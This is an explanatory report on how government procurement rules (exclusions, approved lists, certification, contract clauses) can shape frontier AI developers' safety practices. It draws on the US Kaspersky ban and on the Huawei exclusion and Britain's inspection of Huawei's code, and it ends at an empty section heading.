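# Government procurement rules as a lever on AI developers' safety practices

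## How governments use purchasing to influence suppliers

Government procurement is how public bodies choose suppliers, set contract terms and buy goods and services. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US defence department signed contracts worth $456.0 billion and all other federal agencies together signed contracts worth $303.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Governments have long attached conditions to their contracts that go beyond the purchase itself, such as rules on wages and racial discrimination, and they now attach conditions to AI purchases.

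The suppliers that matter most for AI safety are frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. A government might want to change several of their practices:

- how they protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, since whoever copies the weights can run it
- whether they test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid
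- what safeguards they put around it to limit misuse, such as filters and the monitoring of accounts
- whether they report thefts, serious misuse and other incidents, and to whom

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) urges governments to demand relevant tests, independent evaluations, safety guarantees, incident reporting and clear liability in every major AI purchase.

### Why a buyer can ask for more than a regulator

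A government can set conditions for its suppliers through contracts, without the legal authority over companies' conduct that a regulator needs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co* (1940) arose from a 1936 law that required firms with federal supply contracts above $10,000 to pay a prevailing minimum wage. The Court held that the government has "unrestricted power" to decide with whom it deals and on what terms. Murphy (2022), in *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting*, pairs that ruling with a 1979 appeals court decision under which firms that want government business must meet the government's terms and "others need not".

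US presidents have used this freedom to bypass Congress. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president issue purchasing policies that serve an "economical and efficient" system. Lyndon Johnson used it to require affirmative action from contractors, Barack Obama and Joe Biden to raise the minimum wage for contractors' workers, and Donald Trump to restrict contractors' diversity training. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024), doubts that Congress would have passed any of these policies as general laws.

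This freedom has limits, which affect what a president could ask of an AI developer without new legislation. In 1996 an appeals court struck down an order against contracting with employers that permanently replace strikers. The order was "regulatory in nature" and covered even strikers who did no government work. Six years later the same court upheld an order on labour agreements because it applied only to projects with government funding. Three appeals courts later rejected Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' staff. The power is still broad. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit declined to block a Biden-era mandate for labour agreements on large federal construction projects. Under these rulings, a contract term about testing the model an agency buys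 is easier to defend legally than a term about everything the developer trains. A term about protecting the model's weights probably falls between the two, since the agency's own service depends on that protection.

A supplier can avoid a purchasing term by declining to sell, because the term binds only the firms that sign, whereas a regulation binds every firm in the market. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe a vendor of translation software that refused to give a public agency the accuracy figures it needed to compare bids, saying they were proprietary. Whether a firm benefits from refusing depends on how much the government's business is worth to it and how much compliance would cost.

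US purchasing law sometimes gives the supplier more bargaining power. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, described the ways agencies can buy AI. They mostly buy it as ordinary commercial software, and the rules for commercial purchases limit the government's power to demand more than is customary in the market. The vendor's own terms are then the starting point. Full negotiation gives an agency more room to set terms but takes longer, so agencies tend to avoid it. Agencies can also use an "other transaction", which falls outside the normal procurement rules and leaves nearly all the terms to negotiation. The Pentagon used this method in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

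Although suppliers can walk away from government contracts, the requirements they accept may spread to their other customers. Polsky and Doty argue that a large buyer's specification tends to become everyone's because technology firms do not want to maintain a different product for each jurisdiction. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) made the same point about the Pentagon, whose contract requirements can spread beyond military systems. Neither source measures this effect. For AI, the argument seems strongest for practices that cover the whole company, such as hardening data centres against theft, which protects every customer. It is weaker for safeguards, which a developer can set customer by customer, and it fails even for security if the developer places a copy of the model in an isolated government facility and hardens only that facility.

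### Four instruments

An exclusion bars a named supplier or product from government purchases or systems. For example, US defence rules bar equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from systems for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence.

An approved list specifies which products agencies may buy and excludes or disadvantages all others, as Chinese lists of vetted processors and operating systems do.

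Certification is a finding, by an assessor or by the supplier itself, that a product or company meets a stated standard. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for US defence contractors is one example. For cloud services, governments often also issue an authorization, which allows agencies to use the certified service for data of a given sensitivity.

A supplier that signs a contract agrees to follow its clauses. One Pentagon clause, for example, requires contractors to safeguard certain defence information and report cyber incidents.

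In practice governments combine these methods, usually applying the other three through a clause or a form. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July 2026 revision of its security purchasing rules, shows how this works for the Huawei ban. Each bidder states whether it supplies the banned equipment. If it does, it must state whether it will do so under this contract and give details, and the official may not award the contract unless the department has granted a waiver. If the bidder answers no, the official may rely on that answer unless there is independent reason to doubt it, so even a flat ban depends largely on what suppliers report about themselves.

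### How much weight a demand carries

A minimum condition is a requirement that a bidder must meet to be eligible. An evaluation advantage is an optional feature that raises a bidder's score. The two give suppliers quite different incentives.

Suppose a ministry scores bids out of 100 points, with 40 for price and 10 for independent testing of the model for dangerous capabilities. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and any other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Two bidders differ only in testing and price. The one whose model has been tested bids 100,000 euros. If the other bids 75,000 euros, it gets 40 points for price and none for testing, while its rival gets 30 (40 × 75/100) for price and 10 for testing, so they tie. The ministry is in effect telling suppliers that it will choose an untested model over an otherwise equal tested one if it is more than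 a quarter cheaper.

A minimum condition allows no such trade-off, but it doesn't reward suppliers for exceeding it. This matters most where the cheapest acceptable bid wins, a method the US defence department may use in competitive awards. A developer that tests more thoroughly than the condition requires then spends money without improving its chance of winning. A condition set too high may leave the agency with one bidder or none, and strongly tempted to grant waivers.

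### Following a requirement down the chain

Many agencies have no contract with a frontier developer. They get AI as an added feature of office software they already license, or inside a contractor's product. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that the Australian Public Service, for example, uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. To bind the developer in such a case, a government needs a flowdown, a contract term that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers.

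Suppose a transport ministry orders a chatbot to answer questions about driving licences. Its contract with a software firm requires the firm to notify it within three days if anyone steals the weights of the underlying model, and to pass the same duty on to its own supplier. The firm buys access to the model from a cloud reseller, on standard terms that thousands of other customers accept, so it asks the reseller for an amendment. The reseller's agreement with the developer was signed two years earlier and does not cover theft. The reseller can ask the developer to accept the new duty, but the developer can refuse, since it has no contract with the government and may not even know the ministry exists.

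The software firm can now look for another model, ask the ministry to drop the term, or sign and carry the risk itself. If it signs and a theft goes unreported, the ministry can claim against it. The software firm can claim against the reseller only if the reseller took on the duty, and the reseller has no claim against the developer. The requirement has therefore made the software firm liable without changing the developer's practices. It would change them if the software firm could easily switch to a rival model, or if so many of the reseller's customers made the same request that refusing became expensive.

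US procurement law also has limited reach over subcontractors. According to the Congressional Research Service, contractors must pass some contract terms down to their subcontractors but not others, and the government cannot directly enforce even the terms that are passed down against subcontractors. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) adds that when a model is part of another company's platform, a separate commercial agreement between that company and the developer may govern the model's use. Courts have also limited how far procurement requirements extend along the supply chain. *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (Covington, 2022) recounts the Liberty Mutual case, in which the government could not enforce a non-discrimination order against an insurer that had no direct connection to federal procurement.

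### The layers of US rules

US purchasing rules come in layers that can change at different speeds. Statute is the top layer, and Congress amends it for defence purchasing nearly every year. An executive order needs only the president's signature, but it instructs agencies and does not by itself bind a supplier. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets out how agencies should carry out such an order. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines a July 2025 order against "woke AI" and the December 2025 memorandum that turned it into requirements for vendors of language models. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook, sits below these, and individual agencies supplement it with their own rules. An agency can depart from the FAR for a whole category of contracts by issuing a class deviation. The clause in the contract is the lowest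 layer and the one that binds the supplier.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, followed 112 provisions of defence statutes in *Defense Acquisitions* (2019) and counted the days from enactment to the first implementing step. A final rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) took 526 days on average, an interim FAR rule 377 and a class deviation 187. A determined administration can move much faster. Trump signed an order on contractors' diversity programmes on March 26, 2026, and officials issued a model deviation with the new clause on April 20, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Incorporates New Addressing DEI Discrimination Executive Order Provisions* (2026). New rules normally apply only to later contracts. In this case, contracting officers had until July 24 to add the clause to existing contracts and were to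 consider terminating the contract of any firm that refused, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026).

Officials can withdraw a requirement as quickly as they impose one. In a July 2026 deviation that took effect immediately, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove or revise cybersecurity certification requirements in both new and existing contracts. Defences that could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights may take years to build, so a developer that expects a security requirement to lapse before then has a reason to delay building them.

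### Who the supplier is and what it does

Some procurement rules restrict suppliers based on who owns them, where they are based, or which government can give them orders, while others govern what suppliers do. The Pentagon's deviation does both. It bars telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE by name, and from any firm that the defence secretary reasonably believes to be connected to the Chinese or Russian government. It also preserves the duty to protect defence information and report incidents, which any contractor can meet by taking the required steps.

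A supplier that fails a conduct rule can change its practices, but one that fails an identity rule can only change its owners, leave the market or go to court. The Chinese technology company Alibaba sued, and in July 2026 a federal court in California temporarily suspended one consequence of the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company. Identity rules give the excluded firm little reason to make its product safer, and its competitors may have less reason than before because they face one fewer rival. Such rules can still be justified when a foreign government can order a supplier to insert a flaw in its next update, because inspecting the product today would not rule that out.

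Rules about who a supplier is can overlap with rules about what it does. US law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system to spy on it, deny its use or disrupt it, which combines a judgement about who someone is with one about what they might do. A standard worded as a rule about conduct may also exclude foreign or small firms because they can't afford to meet it.

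Whether purchasing power has improved safety in a given case depends on what the government demanded, whether a supplier could have met the demand by changing its behaviour, what suppliers changed that they would not have changed anyway, and who gained. Who gained matters even when the security concern is real, because a rule that keeps out a dangerous product also keeps out a competitor. The favoured firms then have an interest in keeping the rule whether or not the danger lasts, an outcome usually called protectionist capture.

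## The US ban on Kaspersky software

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company, had about 400 million users in 2017, and fourteen US federal agencies found its software on their systems. That year the federal government banned the software from its own computers, and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned its sale to anyone in the United States. Both decisions rested on concern that the Russian government could give the company orders. The company responded by changing how it worked and inviting outsiders to check.

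### The 2017 directive

Members of Congress began asking about Kaspersky in early 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In May the heads of six intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not use Kaspersky's software on their own computers. On July 11 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the government, dropped the company from its list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). A week later the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security and offered to answer questions. The department replied in August that it would be in touch, but the company did not hear from it again until September 13, when it issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01.

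The directive, an order to civilian agencies about the security of their own systems, gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. It exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products and Kaspersky's own training and threat intelligence services, according to Nextgov's *DHS offers new details on Kaspersky ban* (2017). Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, had considered debarment, the usual procedure for shutting a firm out of federal contracts. She rejected it because it covers only future contracts, for a limited time, and would have left installed software in place.

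Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*, set out the department's reasoning. Antivirus software needs the highest privileges on a machine because it has to inspect every file. Whoever controls it can copy a document to the vendor's servers on the pretext of checking it for viruses, install malicious code disguised as an update, or let particular malware through. Russian law allows the FSB, the country's security service, to intercept traffic on Russian networks and to compel companies to assist it. The department also pointed out that Eugene Kaspersky had studied at a KGB-sponsored institute and had worked for the Russian defence ministry.

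Officials did not publicly show that anyone had misused the software against a federal agency. Duke wrote that the risks existed whether or not the company or the Russian government had already exploited the products. Jeanette Manfra, who wrote the supporting memoranda, testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of government systems. In the *Complaint* (2017) that opened its lawsuit against the department, Kaspersky Lab objected that much of the file consisted of press reports, some with anonymous sources, and that one section of a memorandum was headed "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing". Duke had also read classified material that she said supported her decision. In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor to find and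 take sensitive malware.

The company also argued that the department had singled it out. It said that every antivirus product has the same privileges, every company operating in Russia has the same duty to help the FSB, and American technology firms hold the same FSB licences. Each point is fair on its own, but the department's case depended on the combination. An American vendor with a Moscow sales office does not usually write and update its product there.

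### The statute and the court ruling

Congress made the ban permanent in Section 1634 of the defence authorization act for 2018, which took effect on October 1 of that year. It bars every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". That wording removed the directive's exceptions for embedded code and for military and intelligence systems. The government then wrote the ban into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which applies it to contractors and subcontractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. Congress also named specific companies in Section 889, the 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment.

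Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2018) argued that the statute was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. Congress had named the company, so the dispute was over whether the ban was a punishment. Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismissed the claim in May 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal in November.

Judge Tatel wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). The main test was whether the burden on the company was so far out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that punishment must have been the real aim. Kaspersky argued that Congress had milder options, such as setting an expiry date, allowing purchases on condition that the company stop operating in Russia, or leaving the matter to debarment. Tatel replied that some of these would protect federal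 computers less well and that others would barely help the company, since leaving Russia, for example, would only replace one burden with another. He conceded that two earlier laws the court had upheld contained "escape hatches" that this one lacked, but still found the ban reasonable, calling it "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere".

Under this ruling, Congress can exclude a supplier by name without proving that it did anything wrong or offering it a way to become eligible again, provided the threat is plausible and the remedy proportionate. Tatel stressed that everyone outside the federal government could still buy the software. The courts dismissed Kaspersky's other case without deciding its complaint that Homeland Security had banned its software without first hearing from the company, because striking down the department's directive would have changed nothing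 while the statute stood.

### Lost sales outside the government

Federal agencies' active licences were worth less than $54,000 to Kaspersky, or about 0.03% of its American subsidiary's annual US sales, which implies total US sales of roughly $180 million. The true federal total may have been somewhat higher, since Eugene Kaspersky did not tell CyberScoop whether the figure included sales through resellers. Either way, losing all its federal business would have made little difference to the company's revenue.

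The loss of other American customers hurt Kaspersky Lab far more, because the United States provided about a quarter of its worldwide bookings in 2016. Best Buy and other retailers stopped selling the software. The company told the court that its US retail sales in the third quarter of 2017 had fallen significantly from a year earlier and that customers were returning products in unprecedented numbers, often citing the government's actions. It gave no figures, and it had a legal interest in showing harm. But Homeland Security expected some effect of this kind. Christopher Krebs, a senior official there, said in October 2017 that the directive sent consumers "a fairly strong signal".

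Other governments were divided over Kaspersky. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised departments in December 2017 against using Russian antivirus software on systems that held secrets, and the Dutch government announced in May 2018 that it would phase out Kaspersky's software. But government cybersecurity agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand later took part in the company's training programme. Kaspersky reported worldwide revenue of $698 million for 2017 and $726 million for 2018, so growth in other markets more than made up for its lost American sales.

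The directive thus affected the company mainly by influencing other buyers, and hardly at all through the government's own spending. Rivals likewise gained mainly from other buyers, when retailers dropped Kaspersky's products. Eugene Kaspersky complained to Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the American measures limited competition. But protecting domestic vendors is a weak explanation for the federal ban, because there was so little federal business for them to take.

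### What the company changed

In October 2017 Kaspersky offered its source code and future updates for independent inspection. US officials called the step welcome but insufficient, The Express Tribune reported. The offer grew into the Global Transparency Initiative, which according to Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* the company set up as it faced the US ban. The initiative changed several practices:

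- **Data storage.** Kaspersky moved the processing of suspicious files from users' computers to Zurich. The move began in 2018 and by November 2020 covered users in the European Union, the United States, Canada and several Asia-Pacific countries. The company told Fortune (2018) that an independent organisation would supervise the data and that logs would record every access to it.
- **Code review.** Customers and regulators can examine source code, updates and virus-detection rules at "transparency centres". Kaspersky lists thirteen locations, from Zurich to Bogota, and also offers remote access.
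- **Outside audits.** An accounting firm audited the controls on how the company develops and releases its detection rules. Other assessors certified its information security management.
- **Disclosure.** The company publishes reports every six months on requests from governments and police, and pays up to $100,000 to researchers who report severe flaws.

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from the company, but the changes go well beyond promises of good conduct. A customer worried about careless data handling or a poorly protected update system has more evidence to judge by than before 2017. The changes did less to address concerns about Russia. Kaspersky said the Swiss move covered part of its data infrastructure, and one of its later security certificates still included a data centre in Moscow. Many of its developers also stayed in Russia.

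Frequent updates also limit what code review can catch. A visitor to Zurich can study the version on the screen, but antivirus software constantly receives new detection rules, and a spy would need to send only one harmful update to one customer. To catch it, reviewers would have to check every update before release and confirm that each customer received the same one.

### The 2024 prohibition

The Justice Department asked the Commerce Department in August 2021 to examine Kaspersky's sales to all American customers. Commerce acted under a 2019 executive order that gave it regulatory power over the whole market for technology from firms subject to a "foreign adversary". It subpoenaed the company in 2022, proposed a ban in October 2023 and considered the company's written reply in January 2024.

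The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Final Determination* in June 2024, barring Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers from July 20. From September 29, Kaspersky could no longer send updates to existing customers, and nobody could resell its security software in the United States or build it into other products. Training and purely informational services remained legal. The government also acted against certain Kaspersky executives and related entities, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Kaspersky announced that it would close its US operations because they were no longer viable, International Trade Insights reported.

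In its determination, the bureau set aside the question of the software's quality, arguing that better protection for each customer does not necessarily make the country safer if Russia can turn the product against the United States. Kaspersky had offered to change its US operations and staffing and to add technical safeguards. The bureau found that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the systems, that managers could rewrite internal data policies at will, and that engineers could design flaws into the code. Even if the code were flawless, the company could withhold an update from chosen victims or tell Russian hackers which American machines ran which vulnerable programs. The detailed offers and the bureau's answers are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether a stricter version might have worked.

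### Could any assurance have been enough?

The case for a permanent ban starts with Kaspersky's obligation to comply with the FSB's requests, which the company did not dispute in the Commerce proceedings. An audit can show that the company has sound controls and that its staff follow them, but not what the staff would do under a legal order from a government that can imprison them. The company's honesty doesn't reduce this risk, because the risk comes from the state that governs it. Past conduct is also poor evidence, since a government might wait for a crisis before using the company's access to customers' computers.

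Kaspersky responded in 2017 that the FSB may demand help only for specified duties and that companies can challenge the demands in court. It also pointed out that more than 85% of its sales came from outside Russia, so one proven betrayal would ruin it. The commercial argument gives some reason to doubt that Kaspersky would help the FSB voluntarily, but much less reason to doubt that it would comply if compelled. To accept the legal argument, American agencies would have to rely on Russian courts to restrain Russian intelligence.

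As a partial remedy, an independent American firm could compile the software from inspected code, hold every update, and release it to all customers at once. This would make a targeted malicious update much harder. But holding updates would delay protection against new viruses, inspectors could miss a well-hidden flaw, and inspecting the code would not reveal whether the company had deliberately withheld a virus signature.

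Kaspersky made most of its changes after Congress had permanently banned it, which contradicts the simplest form of the objection that a permanent ban gives a supplier no reason to improve. The company still had customers to reassure in other countries and, until 2024, in the United States. The objection is stronger for the one change that might have met the American concern, which was moving development, staff and control out of Russia. That would have been very expensive and would not have reopened the federal market. Section 1634 has no exception for a company that leaves Russia, and it covers "any successor entity", so even a new owner would have had to persuade Congress to change the law. The 2024 prohibition also covers successors.

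Congress could have let the ban lapse once an independent assessor confirmed that no one under Russian jurisdiction could alter the software or access its users' data. Officials would then have had to verify the software's separation from Russian control and keep checking it. Agencies could easily buy antivirus software from someone else, so that work was hardly worth doing to recover $54,000 of licences. It would be easier to justify for a product with few substitutes.

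## The exclusion of Huawei equipment

Huawei, a private company based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its network equipment and from signing contracts with firms that use it. The contractor rule goes much further than the Kaspersky ban, because a supplier can lose federal business over equipment in its own offices. Britain inspected Huawei's products for a decade before ordering its phone companies to remove them from their 5G networks.

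### Section 889

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019 covers products from five Chinese companies: telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and radios and cameras from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when buyers use them for security purposes. The defence secretary can add firms that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or has ties to. Part A took effect on August 13, 2019 and Part B a year later, according to the government's *Section 889 Policies*.

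Part A stops agencies from buying any equipment, system or service that uses the named equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Part B stops them from signing or renewing a contract with a firm that uses such equipment, even if the firm doesn't use it for government work. The law exempts equipment that cannot route users' traffic or expose its contents, and services such as roaming that connect to another company's network. It also bars agencies from spending loan and grant money on the equipment, although recipients may keep using equipment they bought with other money.

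Suppose a tent maker sells most of its tents to campsites but earns $150,000 a year in profit from an army contract. Its warehouse uses Huawei routers only for private orders. The tents contain no electronics, so Part A does not affect them. Under Part B, the army cannot renew the contract while the firm uses the routers, and replacing them would cost $400,000. If the firm expects the army to keep buying for five years, it would earn $750,000 and will replace the routers. If it expects only two more years, it will probably give up the contract. A competitor with the same routers and no federal customers can keep using them.

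According to the Department of Defense, each bidder must state every year, after a "reasonable inquiry", whether it uses the equipment. The rule does not require an audit, but a company with offices in many countries must still find out what equipment is installed in them. The agencies that wrote the rule in 2020 expected it to cost about $12 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion a year after that. The original contract clause required contractors to apply Part A to their subcontractors, but not Part B, which kept the cost from spreading further.

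An agency head could grant a firm one waiver, which had to end within two years of the date the rule took effect. The firm had to justify the delay, disclose all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant waivers in the interest of national security. These provisions help agencies and contractors that need time or have no alternative, but they set no standard for Huawei to meet.

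### Huawei's court challenge

Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019, objecting in its complaint that the ban would stand even if officials definitively found that the company had no connection to the Chinese government. Its main argument was that Congress had punished a named company without a trial, which Kaspersky had already argued and lost. Judge Amos Mazzant of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected that argument in February 2020 in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America* (2020).

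Mazzant relied heavily on the Kaspersky ruling. The House intelligence committee had investigated Huawei and ZTE in 2011 and 2012 and advised agencies and contractors to exclude their equipment, but it made no finding of wrongdoing. The lack of a finding helped the government in court, because a law looks less like a punishment when it doesn't declare anyone guilty.

Huawei argued that Congress could have allowed equipment that passed independent security tests. The committee had considered that option in 2012 and decided that testing could not be done adequately at the scale of American networks and might create a false sense of security. But it accepted that evaluating a product from design to retirement could give buyers reason to trust it. Mazzant noted that Huawei had offered no evidence that testing had improved since then.

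Parts of his reasoning fit Section 889 less well than the Kaspersky ban. He repeated the earlier court's point that all other customers remained free to buy the products, but Part B makes customers that want federal contracts choose between those contracts and the products. He also held that the ban was not permanent, because the Director of National Intelligence can waive it and Congress passes a new defence authorization act every year. But Section 889 has no expiry date, and the Pentagon's July 2026 rules still apply it.

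### Removing what carriers had already installed

Section 889 did not require private phone companies to remove equipment they already had. A separate law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, reimburses smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, runs the programme, usually called "rip and replace".

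Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 to help carriers replace the excluded equipment. The carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first offer carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs. From 2022 until April 2025, many small companies did not have enough money to replace the equipment they were running, which their government considered dangerous.

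In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC used the loan to increase funding for carriers with up to two million customers to the full amount of their estimates. Level 3, whose applications the FCC had earlier refused for lack of money, received about 30% of its estimated costs. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction that had winning bids of $3.57 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, 2026).

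Most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified complete removal in 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC gave most of the others more time. In late September, Neenan reported that the FCC had recently granted further extensions (*Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, 2026).

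Money is no longer the main obstacle for smaller carriers. About 35% of those reporting to the FCC in spring 2026 had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share of six months earlier, and others lacked workers or permits or were delayed by bad weather. Replacing network equipment takes longer than uninstalling antivirus software, which an agency can do in a day, because a rural carrier needs new radios and a crew at every mast. Checking the work is also difficult. A carrier in Utah admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

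### Britain's inspection centre

British phone companies used Huawei far more than the large American carriers did, so a ban would have cost Britain more. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say on which products the staff examined. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the evaluation centre's work each year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the evaluation centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

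The staff examined some products in isolation and others as part of a phone company's actual network. They completed 39 product evaluations and three network evaluations in 2018. On average, they examined every relevant product at least once every two years. They reported faults to the phone companies, the government and Huawei's engineers.

The inspectors also had to check whether the code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the file that the equipment runs. The centre tried to build that file itself and compare it with Huawei's version. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* found that Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. Build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some outdated tools could produce different results from the same code.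 Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British phone company could install that version. After eight years, the inspectors still could not be confident that they had examined the software in use. A government that tests an AI model has a similar problem if the developer later changes the model.

The code was also poor. One 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Each copy needs its own security fixes, so engineers could easily miss some. Under Huawei's internal rules, programmers were supposed to avoid certain commands that copy data without checking whether it fits, because attackers can exploit them to overwrite memory. In software that handled untrusted traffic, unsafe versions still made up between 9% and 22% of the commands used, depending on the type of command. Some programmers had given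 an unsafe command a safe-sounding name, which hid the problem from anyone reviewing the code.

The National Cyber Security Centre saw these defects as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit, and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk.

### What Huawei promised and fixed

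Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how the whole company develops software. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify. The board had already asked for a repair plan for the 4G base station alone. Huawei got an extra week to write that plan, but submitted a document that mostly described its existing processes. It then got four more weeks and made no substantive progress.

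Huawei fixed some of the problems. A later version of the base station software had six full copies of OpenSSL instead of 70 and much less duplicated code, but it also appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. The board's 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with sustained progress on specific faults, including replacing circuit boards that relied on an obsolete component. But it found "no overall improvement" during 2020 towards the quality the government expected. Huawei emphasised the sustained progress in its reply to Capacity. Both findings can be true, because a company can fix each fault that inspectors report and keep producing new ones by the same methods.

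According to Total Telecom, the government has not published the board's annual report since 2021. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the $2 billion programme, which should have ended around 2024, made Huawei's software safer.

### Why Britain ordered removal

In January 2020, after the critical 2019 report had been published, the British government decided to let Huawei stay in 5G networks but barred it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later it reversed that decision. Phone companies had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years.

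The official reason for the change was a US export control. In May 2020 the Commerce Department moved to stop chip factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for them. The inspectors knew the existing products, and the 2019 report had warned that new ones would be harder to manage. The government was also under pressure from Washington and from its own members of Parliament, who had rebelled over Huawei in March.

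The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and the board considered this a sign that the arrangement was working. But inspection gave the government little power to make Huawei build better products. Phone companies kept buying the equipment for most of the decade while the criticism accumulated. Britain's cybersecurity agency first demanded proper control over software versions in 2010 and was still asking for it in 2019.

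### Purchasing bans and export controls

Huawei's annual reports help separate the effects of the purchasing ban and the export controls. Revenue grew in 2019 and 2020, reaching 891 billion yuan, while both parts of Section 889 came into force. In 2021 it fell by 29%, to 637 billion yuan. Sales of phones and other consumer products roughly halved, while sales to telecom carriers fell by only about 7%. Section 889 targets network equipment and has little bearing on what Chinese shoppers buy. The export controls cut off the advanced chips that Huawei's phones needed and led the company to sell its Honor phone brand in November 2020.

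Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, or about $118 billion, by 2024, and around 71% of it came from China. The purchasing ban probably cost the company little directly, because the largest American carriers already avoided its equipment. Its US subsidiary told the court that it served 85 American carriers, many of them small. It is unclear how much equipment contractors elsewhere removed because of Part B.

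Other rules now close the American market more completely than a purchasing ban could, because they bind every seller and buyer in the country, whether or not they deal with the government. In June 2026 the FCC extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models, according to Deng's *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear* (2026). In July it voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese firms, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).

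Huawei changed its engineering mainly because of the British arrangement, under which it had customers to keep and inspectors told it exactly what was wrong. Section 889 may have helped indirectly. Huawei promised the $2 billion within months after the law passed, when other governments were also considering bans and Britain's approval had become more valuable to it. But no change to its software could have made Huawei eligible for US federal contracts.

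### Security and commercial rivalry

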